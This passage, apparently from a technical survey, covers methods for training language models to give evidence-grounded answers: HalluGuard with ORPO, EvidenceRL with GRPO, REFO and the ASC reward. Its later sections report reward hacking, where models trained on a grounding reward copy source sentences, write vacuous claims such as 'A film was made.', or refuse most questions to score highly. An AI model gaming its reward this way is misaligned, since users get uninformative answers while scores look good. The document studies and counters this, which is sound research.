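Two experts checked a sample of 100 pairs without knowing which response was the chosen one. They agreed on 75 pairs, and in 71 of those they preferred the chosen response. Across all 200 judgements, they preferred it 83.5% of the time. Model size is thus a fairly good guide to which response is better, although the experts disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, and the sample came from pairs that had already passed both filters, or at least the pipeline's ranking.

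The generated claims may be too easy. The prompt for contradictions requires claims "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read". In one example, the document reports that Apple's shares hit a record high, and the claim is that they fell sharply. A verifier also has to catch small errors, such as the wrong opponent in APO's pair about the Vikings.

The two responses can differ in length, style and quality of reasoning as well as in verdict. The filters don't require the rejected verdict to be wrong, so in some pairs both verdicts may be correct. *EAVer* (2026) instead uses pairs that differ only in the verdict. When a fact-checking model reaches a wrong verdict, its full record of searches and notes becomes the rejected response, and a copy with the verdict corrected becomes the chosen one. This produced only 794 pairs, of which 405 correct a false "supported" and 389 correct a false "unsupported",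 so a model cannot satisfy them all by becoming stricter.

### Odds ratio preference optimisation

HalluGuard learns from its pairs through odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). This method, from Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model.

For an answer of m tokens, let p(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/m). This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length. The odds compare this value with its complement:

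odds(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))

The loss for one pair is

loss = −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x) ] )

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. The constant λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. HalluGuard uses 0.1, and Hong and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models.

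If p is 0.60 for the chosen verdict on the church and 0.75 for the rejected one, their odds are 1.5 and 3. The ratio is 0.5, and σ(log 0.5) is one third. The SFT loss is 0.51 and the penalty before weighting is 1.10, so the total is 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.62. The table shows how the loss changes if training moves one or both values of p.

| p, chosen | p, rejected | SFT loss | Weighted penalty | Total |
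|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Raising the probability of the chosen answer helps far more than lowering the probability of the rejected one. Unlike plain DPO, ORPO also penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability.

ORPO uses no reference model, so it keeps one copy of the model's weights in memory where DPO normally keeps two. For a model of 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the second copy would take about 8 gigabytes. ORPO also needs only two forward passes (runs of the model over a text) per pair, instead of four.

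ORPO's memory saving probably mattered less for HalluGuard, because Bergeron and colleagues trained it with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added layers, which here equalled 0.81% of the model. DPO can then compute its reference probabilities by switching those layers off, so it does not need a second copy of the model either.

Training took 16 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU and used about 7.35 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Bergeron and colleagues give no such figures for generating the data, though that was probably the larger job. The steps above imply that it took about 510,000 model responses, about 424,000 of them from models with 32 to 123 billion parameters.

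### Results and ablations

The main test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. One of them, RAGTruth, contains claims from answers that models wrote using retrieved documents. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects and the share of supported claims that it accepts.

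| Verifier | Parameters | RAGTruth | All eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 82.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4 billion | 83.7 | 73.8 |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 84.0 | 75.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 84.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, source of the chosen responses | 32 billion | 85.9 | 77.6 |

On RAGTruth, HalluGuard matched MiniCheck-7B and beat Granite Guardian at about half their size. But most of that performance was already present in Qwen3-4B, the model it started from. Training added only 0.3 points on RAGTruth, well within the margin of error. Across all eleven datasets, it added 1.9 points, nearly all from two of them. The score rose by 11.2 points on WiCE, which checks Wikipedia sentences against their sources, and by 8.8 on ClaimVerify, which comes from the audit of search engines by Liu, Zhang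 and Liang. On a set of news summaries, the score fell by 3.8.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) report higher scores in the conference version of *HalluGuard*, 84.4 on RAGTruth and 77.1 overall. The ablations below are from the 2025 version.

| Version | All eleven datasets |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.7 |
| Without the two-judge filter | 75.3 |
| Without written reasoning | 67.6 |
| SFT on the chosen responses, without ORPO's penalty | 48.1 |

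The two-judge filter needed about 166,000 comparisons by large models and added 0.4 points. Written reasoning helped much more, especially on RAGTruth, where turning it off lowered the score by 21.8 points. But generating that reasoning makes each check slower. MiniCheck-7B returns only a label, so HalluGuard doesn't necessarily use less compute per check, even though it is smaller.

Bergeron and colleagues take the SFT result as evidence that preference training is crucial. But the SFT model scored 48.1, which is worse than random guessing and 25.7 points below the untrained model. The test counts any response in the wrong format as an error, so the SFT model may have judged claims reasonably well but formatted its verdicts incorrectly. Without a count of malformed responses, the comparison is weak evidence about the value of rejected answers.

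SFT can produce a good verifier. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 24,100 examples of written reasoning, and it scored 78.1 on the same benchmark. Further training with GRPO, which rewarded correct labels and formatting, lowered the score to 74.2. The model had begun to accept claims that reused the document's wording, whether or not the document supported them.

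### Newer verifiers

Larger specialised models have since overtaken HalluGuard on RAGTruth. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading published scores as of 15 November 2026. The top five are all "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text. The best, nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs, has 27 billion parameters and scores 90.5 on RAGTruth and 79.5 overall. A version with 9 billion parameters, nimble-v4, scores 88.9 and 77.8.

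Nimble-v4 clearly leads HalluGuard on RAGTruth, but on the full benchmark it is only 0.7 points above the 2026 version with more than twice the parameters. Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines three commercial models and scores 79.51 overall, level with nimble-v4-max. They calculate that this score has a 95% confidence interval about two points wide.

ThinknCheck also scores higher than HalluGuard with a quarter of the parameters, and a variant with extra scientific and arithmetic examples reached 79.2. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on the benchmark's development set, which comes from the same datasets as the test set, while HalluGuard was trained only on synthetic claims.

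FaithLens is harder to compare because Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark and a different measure, macro-F1. FaithLens averaged 86.4 on twelve datasets, ahead of MiniCheck's 80.7 and about equal to GPT-5.2's 86.1. On RAGTruth it scored 86.8, about the same as MiniCheck's 86.9.

The cleaning followed *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which looked for faulty labels by re-examining examples where models disagreed with the human annotators. According to Si and colleagues, 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Differences of a point or two between verifiers are small compared with these rates.

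### What 84% means when most claims are supported

On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282, a success rate of 77.7%. It passed 13,649 supported claims and wrongly flagged 1,396, a success rate of 90.7%. The two rates average 84.2%. These counts leave out 60 of the dataset's claims. Treating those 60 as errors gives exactly 84.0%, so HalluGuard probably answered them in the wrong format.

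Only 41% of the 2,380 claims that HalluGuard flagged were unsupported. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by about twelve to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. A verifier that accepted every claim would be right on 92% of them, compared with 90% for HalluGuard, but it would catch no errors and have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

If HalluGuard's two rates stayed the same, the meaning of a flag would depend on how common unsupported claims are:

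| Share of claims that are unsupported | Flags that are correct | Passed claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 20% |
| 7.8% (RAGTruth) | 41% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 15% | 0.5% |

*HALLMARK* (2026) describes the same problem in verifiers that check whether cited publications exist. When 2% of entries are false, one in six flags from the most precise verifier is correct, compared with one in 39 from the least precise.

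A verifier can have higher balanced accuracy than another and still be wrong more often when it flags a claim as unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a balanced accuracy of 87.8 on RAGTruth and catches 90.8% of unsupported claims, but it also flags 15.1% of supported ones, so only about a third of its flags are correct. One of its component models scores 85.8 when used alone, but nearly half of its flags are correct because it raises fewer false alarms.

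When a verifier like HalluGuard is used to build preference pairs, its approvals are more reliable than its flags. Suppose a developer accepts an answer as "chosen" only if none of its 20 claims is flagged. If errors are independent and unsupported claims are as common as in RAGTruth, about two-thirds of the accepted answers will be fully supported. But only 14% of fully supported answers will be accepted, so the developer has to generate about seven for each one kept. Comparing the number of flags in two answers, as VERI-DPO does, discards far fewer good candidates.

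## EvidenceRL: scoring new answers during training instead of storing pairs

A verifier can also score new answers as the model writes them during training, so preference pairs don't have to be stored beforehand. This is called online training, while offline training uses a fixed set of stored answers. The two can teach different things because a model's mistakes change during training. Suppose a model learns from stored pairs to stop mentioning steel cables on the Harwick footbridge, but starts telling cyclists that they can cross. The stored pairs still penalise the cables and contain nothing about cyclists. In online training, a verifier can catch the new mistake when it scores the model's new answers.

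In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models online to diagnose heart patients and answer bar exam questions. On the diagnosis task, they compared their method with fDPO ("faithful DPO"), which learns from stored pairs.

### Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)

EvidenceRL learns through GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The algorithm repeats four steps:

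1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

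PPO, the older algorithm, compares each answer's score with a prediction from a second model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computation the second model would need.

GRPO also limits how far one group of answers can move the model. In EvidenceRL, training stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the answer, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it is 20% lower. As in RLHF, training also penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference model.

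### The reward

The medical data come from MIMIC-IV-Ext, a set of intensive-care records, with 3,700 patients for training and 1,000 for testing. The model reads a record without its diagnostic summaries and returns five ranked heart diagnoses, each with its reasoning. During training it writes eight answers per patient, and each answer earns

reward = format + correctness + 2 · (grounding + 1) / 2

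Format is 1 if a program can read the answer and find five diagnoses with reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the share of the top three diagnoses that match a reference diagnosis. A program identifies matches by comparing numerical representations of the two names, which takes less computation than asking a language model. When Tamo and colleagues checked the program against a language model's judgements, 98.0% of the matches it accepted were right, but it recognised only 58.0% of the correct diagnoses, often missing those expressed in different words.

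Grounding runs from −1 to 1. For each piece of evidence, a small frozen model estimates the probability that the evidence entails the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it:

score = P(entails) − P(contradicts)

Each piece combines the patient's main complaint and history with one other section of the record, such as the imaging report, or with one retrieved passage. Checking the whole record at once would exceed the small model's input limit and bury the relevant section. For each diagnosis, the program keeps the score furthest from zero. If the physical exam scores +0.10, the imaging report +0.85 and the electrocardiogram −0.40, the result is +0.85, and the electrocardiogram's moderate contradiction has no effect. If the electrocardiogram scored −0.90, the result would be −0.90. The grounding term averages these results over the top three diagnoses.

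The table works through an invented group of four answers, in which the mean reward is 2.6 and the standard deviation 0.86.

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Grounding | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses, supported reasoning | 1 | 1 | +0.8 | 3.8 | +1.39 |
| Right diagnoses, contradicted reasoning | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.23 |
| Wrong diagnoses, supported reasoning | 1 | 0 | +0.8 | 2.8 | +0.23 |
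| Wrong diagnoses, contradicted reasoning | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.4 | −1.39 |

EvidenceRL's reward separates the two right answers by their use of the evidence, as intended. But in this group it also reinforces a wrong answer and discourages a right one, because grounding can change the reward by up to 2 points and correctness by only 1. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), another medical method that uses GRPO, has a "gated" reward that is also meant to separate right answers by their use of the evidence.

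When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. When the rewards are nearly equal, small errors by the scorer can steer the training, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four answers earn 3.79, 3.80, 3.80 and 3.81, the best one gets an advantage of +1.41, slightly more than the best answer in the table.

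### Results on heart patients

Tamo and colleagues call a diagnosis evidence-based if it is correct and its grounding score is above 0.5. The table gives the share of top-three diagnoses that meet this standard. It also gives F1, which combines how many of the top-three diagnoses are correct with how many of the reference diagnoses they cover. A language model judged correctness in the test.

| Model | Evidence-based, untrained | fDPO | EvidenceRL | F1, untrained | fDPO | EvidenceRL |
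|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.8% | 37.9% | 61.6% | 37.0 | 38.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4% | 39.5% | 55.3% | 38.2 | 39.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 35.1% | 47.6% | 42.4% | 44.2 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.0% | 37.0% | 38.0% | 46.5 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39.1% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 52.2 | 53.1 | 54.9 |

EvidenceRL did much better than fDPO on the two Llama models. On the Gemma models, the two methods' F1 scores were within two points of each other, and fDPO produced more evidence-based diagnoses in two cases out of three.

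These results come from the same grounding scorer used in training. With an independent scorer, the share of evidence-based diagnoses still rose for all five models, but by only 1.0 to 16.0 points. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B was therefore at most 16.0 points, compared with 29.8 in the table. Tamo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the second scorer's lack of medical training, though some of the original gain may also come from the models learning what scores well with the first scorer.

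### Other differences between EvidenceRL and fDPO

To build the pairs for fDPO, eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answered for every training patient. The answer with the best grounding score became the chosen one, and the answer with the worst became the rejected one. A filter then kept only pairs with a wide gap in grounding, which left 2,292 pairs covering 62% of the patients. Neither the selection nor the filter checked whether the diagnoses were right.

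fDPO's lack of a correctness signal probably explains most of the difference in F1. When Tamo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on correctness and format alone, its F1 reached 57.5, higher than with the full reward. SFT on answers that were both correct and grounded reached 49.1, compared with 38.7 for fDPO, and produced more evidence-based diagnoses (41.3% against 37.9%). A diagnosis must be correct to count as evidence-based, so ignoring correctness puts fDPO at a disadvantage on both measures.

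fDPO also learned from other models' answers, some of them written by much larger models. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a fairer test, with pairs drawn from the model's own answers. The amount of data differed too. At eight answers per patient and two passes through the data, EvidenceRL scored about 59,000 answers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from training online.

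Adding the grounding reward to the correctness and format rewards raised Llama-3.2-3B's average grounding score from 56.4 to 77.0, on a scale from −100 to 100, but lowered its F1 by three points. Grounding also improved for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, while their F1 fell by 2.9 and 4.9 points.

### Bar exam questions and the need for reference answers

For the legal test, Tamo and colleagues trained four models on 954 questions from Bar Exam QA. The grounding reward compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with the passage that supports the correct answer.

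After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave a correct and evidence-based answer to 41.0% of the test questions, up from 18.8%. Correct answers that the passage contradicted fell from 12.8% to 4.3% (the paper's text misprints the second figure as 43.3%). Accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, within a margin of error of about nine points, so the training mainly changed the reasoning behind the answers. The other three models also became more evidence-based. The paper reports a test set of 173 questions, although its percentages fit 117. It has no legal results for fDPO, so this test can't be used to compare online and offline training.

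EvidenceRL needs reference answers but no preference labels. fDPO doesn't need preference labels either, because an automatic scorer produces its pairs. For the heart patients, EvidenceRL's reference answers come from diagnosis codes already in the hospital records. For the bar exam, they come from the official answers, but Zheng and colleagues annotated the supporting passages by hand.

Other online methods need reference answers that take a lot of work to make. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to name the source sentences behind each sentence it writes, and to state whether that sentence quotes them, condenses them or draws an inference from them. The reward compares these links with those in a reference answer. To make the references, GPT-4o proposed the links, three annotators screened them, and three experts checked whether the sources supported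 each sentence. The training data contain 17,796 reference answers, 5,256 of them for GRPO.

### Stored and new answers under the same reward

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. EvidenceRL lacks this comparison, but theirs did not test grounding. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B and scored the model's own answers, using a program for mathematics and a reward model for general requests. In offline DPO, the model wrote all its answers before training. In semi-online DPO, the latest version of the model replaced the one writing answers after a set number of updates, and in online DPO it did so after every update.

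The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares replies to general requests. A correction to the win rate removes the advantage of longer replies.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
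| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Using new answers made a large difference, especially on general requests, but choosing between DPO and GRPO had little effect. The answers did not always have to come from the latest model. DPO scored 58.9 on Math500 when it switched to the latest model only every 100 updates. This semi-online training is also easier to run, because many computers can generate answers in parallel between switches.

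*DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern with fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Stored and new answers worked about equally well early on, when the model still resembled the version that had written the stored ones, but new answers were clearly better later.

Online training also wastes questions. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, about half the questions in each batch contributed nothing because the model's answers to a question were all correct or all incorrect. The model's wording also became much less varied as training went on, which makes groups of near-identical answers more likely.

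These results make it plausible that part of EvidenceRL's gain came from new answers. They don't show how large that part was, because a mathematics checker is far more reliable than a grounding scorer.

### REFO: new pairs in every round

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, kept DPO but had the model replace its own pairs as it improved. Each of five rounds uses 1,000 search questions with a passage for each, and has two stages:

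1. The model answers each question with the passage and again without it. The answer written with the passage is the chosen one. The model then trains on these pairs.
2. The newly trained model and its previous version both answer with the passage. The new model's answer is the chosen one. This stage can run twice, but it stops early if the model's test score does not improve.

A verifier scores both answers in each pair and discards the pair unless the chosen answer is better supported than the rejected one by a fixed margin. With at most three sets of pairs per round, the whole run uses no more than 15,000 pairs. Nobody has to label them or write reference answers.

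The table compares REFO with Context-DPO, which trains on stored pairs about false passages. Both tests, NQ-Swap and ConFiQA, use altered passages and count an answer as correct if it follows the passage. The NQ-Swap questions come from Google searches, and the ConFiQA column covers the questions in which every fact is changed.

| Model | NQ-Swap, untrained | Context-DPO | REFO | ConFiQA, untrained | Context-DPO | REFO |
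|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.5 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 | 79.6 | 87.8 | 27.8 | 51.5 | 69.8 |

REFO did better in five of the six comparisons, although its training passages were ordinary search results and ConFiQA is Context-DPO's own test. It also raised Llama-3-8B's score on Google questions with unaltered passages from 80.2% to 92.0%, compared with 82.9% for Context-DPO. Again, the gain has more than one possible source, because the two methods used different questions as well as different pairs, and Wang and colleagues started REFO from models that already had some fine-tuning for faithfulness.

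Their ablation is a more direct test. Without the second stage, Llama and Mistral improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower score, so comparing successive versions of the model did help. The verifier helped Llama and Qwen but not Mistral, possibly because its thresholds removed too many of Mistral's pairs.

### When the reward covers only the final answer

A model can reach the right answer through reasoning that the evidence does not support. *GRACE*, a June 2026 benchmark by Pham, Le and Luu, measures this by labelling each step of a model's written reasoning. It is unrelated to the training method and the benchmark of the same name in earlier sections. A step is faithful if the supplied text states it or logically implies it. People labelled 2,044 steps from 437 answers, and 49.5% of the answers with at least one unfaithful step still ended correctly. One question asks for the main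 airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages do not say where the team is based, so the model recalled that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and correctly named Stockholm Arlanda. The researchers picked answers on which automatic judges disagreed, so the share may differ in ordinary use.

They also trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO. One version of the reward scored only format and the F1 of the final answer, while the other added the share of reasoning steps that a small verifier judged faithful. The table gives answer F1 on questions that combine facts from several passages, and the average faithfulness of the steps as judged by a larger Qwen model.

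| Model | F1, untrained | Answer reward | With step reward | Faithfulness, untrained | Answer reward | With step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 49.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Training with the answer reward alone more than doubled the smallest model's F1 but made its reasoning less faithful. The step reward reversed this loss of faithfulness without lowering F1, whereas EvidenceRL's grounding reward lowered F1 by a few points. The benefit was much smaller for the larger models. The evaluation is partly circular, because the Qwen judge was one of three models that had labelled the verifier's training data. A Gemma judge gave similar results, but a Gemma model had also helped with the labelling.

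Rewarding only right answers can make reasoning more grounded. In EvidenceRL's ablation, the correctness and format rewards alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's average grounding score from 45.3 to 56.4. The heart patients' records contain most of the information needed for a diagnosis, so reading them closely helps a model answer correctly. A model has more opportunity to answer from memory when the question is about a well-known city.

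## Copied sentences: how models exploit a reward for supported text

The surest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the passages. In the Harwick case, the sentence "The footbridge closed on 3 March for work on its deck" is grounded because it repeats the council's notice, but it does not say when the bridge reopened. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding models for the share of their sentences that are supported teaches them to copy. They propose a reward that counts only sentences the model writes itself.

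### Why the reward favours copying

Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise. In answers from four untrained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the reward's verifier, MiniCheck-7B, rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the questions. The gap also appears in human judgements, as RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

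Suppose a share ρ (rho) of an answer's sentences is copied. Let c be the share of copied sentences that the verifier accepts, and w the share of authored sentences that it accepts. The reward is the share of all sentences that it accepts:

reward = ρ · c + (1 − ρ) · w = w + ρ · (c − w)

As long as c is larger than w, copying more raises the reward even if the model's own writing is no more reliable. With w = 0.80 and c = 0.95, an answer that is 40% copied earns 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86, and one that is 70% copied earns 0.905. To gain as much by writing better while still copying 40%, the model would have to raise w from 0.80 to 0.875, which means removing more than a third of the unsupported sentences it writes itself.

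Real answers follow the same pattern. Among eight answers to the same question, those that copied more tended to get a higher reward, for every model and every set of questions. Picking the answer with the highest reward therefore favours copying before any training.

### What the models learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA. In the table, a vacuous sentence, such as "The footbridge at Harwick reopened to pedestrians," is one that the verifier accepts with only the question as evidence. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

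| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 56 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
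| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 60 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Plain GRPO, the online method used in EvidenceRL, brought the reward close to its maximum but made the answers much worse. The answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. The model was prompted to answer in its own words, but the reward did not enforce this.

Llama-3.1-8B exploited the reward differently. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match was 0.5.

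With the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, copying stayed at its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. A stronger penalty would not solve this. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under a penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β). At any β, this favours whatever earns a high reward, including copied text and refusals. Raising β weakens the intended improvement along with the exploit.

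The copy penalty multiplies the share of copied words in an answer by a set amount and subtracts the result from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiplier to c − w, measured on the model's own answers, so that copying a sentence would earn no more than writing one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Since the average reward was still 92.0, the verifier must have scored most of these refusals as supported.

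For DPO, the researchers paired the untrained model's answers and chose the answer with the higher reward in each pair. Copying rose by 14.6 points. They then kept only pairs whose shares of copied words differed by at most two percentage points and whose sentence counts differed by at most one. Copying still rose by 6.1 points, so matching removed more than half of the effect.

Part of the remaining increase may come from close paraphrase, which the matching does not control for. Among non-vacuous authored sentences, the verifier accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 74.8% of the third that least resembled one. A chosen answer can therefore paraphrase the passages more closely than the rejected one without containing more copied words.

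Developers can also match pairs for length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* accepted a pair only if its two answers differed in length by no more than about 10%, because the more accurate answer is usually shorter. VERI-DPO's coverage controls also discourage short summaries, but neither safeguard limits copying.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every word of an answer the same advantage. A copied sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more probable, and a grounded sentence in a low-scoring answer becomes less probable. In the untrained models' answers, GRPO would have reinforced copied sentences almost as often as grounded ones (72.0% compared with 75.5%, excluding sentences from answers with exactly average rewards).

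Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), the method Pham and colleagues propose, changes both the reward and the advantage. A sentence must pass three tests to earn credit:

1. Copy test: fewer than half of its words are copied.
2. Vacuity test: the verifier does not accept it from the question alone.
3. Support test: the verifier accepts it from the passages.

The credit for a sentence that passes depends on p, the probability of support that the verifier assigns to it:

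credit = 1 − log p / log 0.5, for p above 0.5

A sentence with p = 0.6 receives a reward of 0.26 and one with p = 0.9 receives 0.85, so the model gets more reward by writing sentences that the verifier scores with high confidence. A sentence that fails any test receives no reward.

ASC then calculates advantages as GRPO does, but for sentences instead of whole answers. It compares each sentence's credit with those of all sentences in the group of sampled answers. The table applies both methods to two invented three-sentence answers, assuming that the verifier is certain of every supported sentence. Answer A has two grounded authored sentences and a copied one, so its share of supported sentences is 1. Answer B has two grounded authored sentences and an unsupported one, so its share is 2/3.

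| Sentence | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A, copied | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| A, two grounded sentences | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| B, two grounded sentences | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| B, unsupported | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two grounded sentences in answer B. ASC reinforces all four grounded sentences and discourages the other two. A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earned credit.

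### Results and human checks

Pham and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on those two collections and on three others not used in training, giving 20 combinations of model and test set. Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and a second verifier counted the supported sentences. Neither verifier was used in training. At the median, ASC cut the share of unsupported authored sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones per answer by 46%.

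The next table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five test sets. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does, but gives the same reward to every supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones. ASC, the sentence reward and both GRPO baselines all include the KL penalty.

| Method | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
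|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.65% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO | 3.92% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.92% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.09% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.87% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but the model refuses four questions in five.

ASC improves on the sentence reward mainly by getting the model to write more. On the other three models, the sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate than ASC, but ASC produced more supported authored sentences on all four. The sentence reward also increased copying by a median of 3.8 points, while ASC reduced it in every setting. That increase is just above the three-point rise that Pham and colleagues count as a shortcut, so whether it is an exploit depends partly on their choice of threshold.

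Training Qwen3.5-9B with ASC but without the copy test raised copying to 33.3%, above its level before training. Removing the vacuity test raised the error rate on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5%.

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators then checked one authored sentence from before training and one from after ASC, without knowing which model had written them. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of about a quarter. The reduction for the same model on the full ELI5 test, as rated by Gemma, was 38%. The improvement is real, but it may be smaller than the automatic ratings indicate.

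The evidence that readers would prefer the new answers is weaker. In 75 comparisons across the models, the annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original 12 times, and the rest were ties. Chance could explain that difference. Two language models acting as judges rated ASC about the same as the original and the copy penalty much lower.

For one question about California tax, the supplied passage says that the state does not tax California Lottery winnings but does tax winnings from other jurisdictions. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B wrote that California does not tax lottery winnings, which is too broad. The versions trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, with or without the copy penalty, declined to answer. ASC's version stated the rule correctly but added unrequested detail about how winners can choose between a lump sum and 30 annual payments.

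None of ASC's three tests requires a sentence to help answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a more extreme case, in which a model asked who Leon Wildes was said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To address this, the paper used a reward that combined accuracy, the number of correct facts (with diminishing returns), and a bonus, which ASC lacks, if a judge preferred the answer to one from a reference model. Across six benchmarks, this lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct facts by 23%.

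The copy test also compares only wording, so a close paraphrase passes. Models trained with ASC did not exploit this much. They wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 settings, and 9.2% of their authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold, compared with 11.3% for the original models.

ASC has a more serious weakness in handling refusals. Across all the tests, Gemma judged that the passages did not answer 85% of the questions that the original models had declined. ASC's models answered most of those questions anyway, and Gemma usually rated the refusal higher. Trust-Align rewards correct refusals, and Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a similar objective. They tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and trained each baseline only once.

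### When copying is the right behaviour

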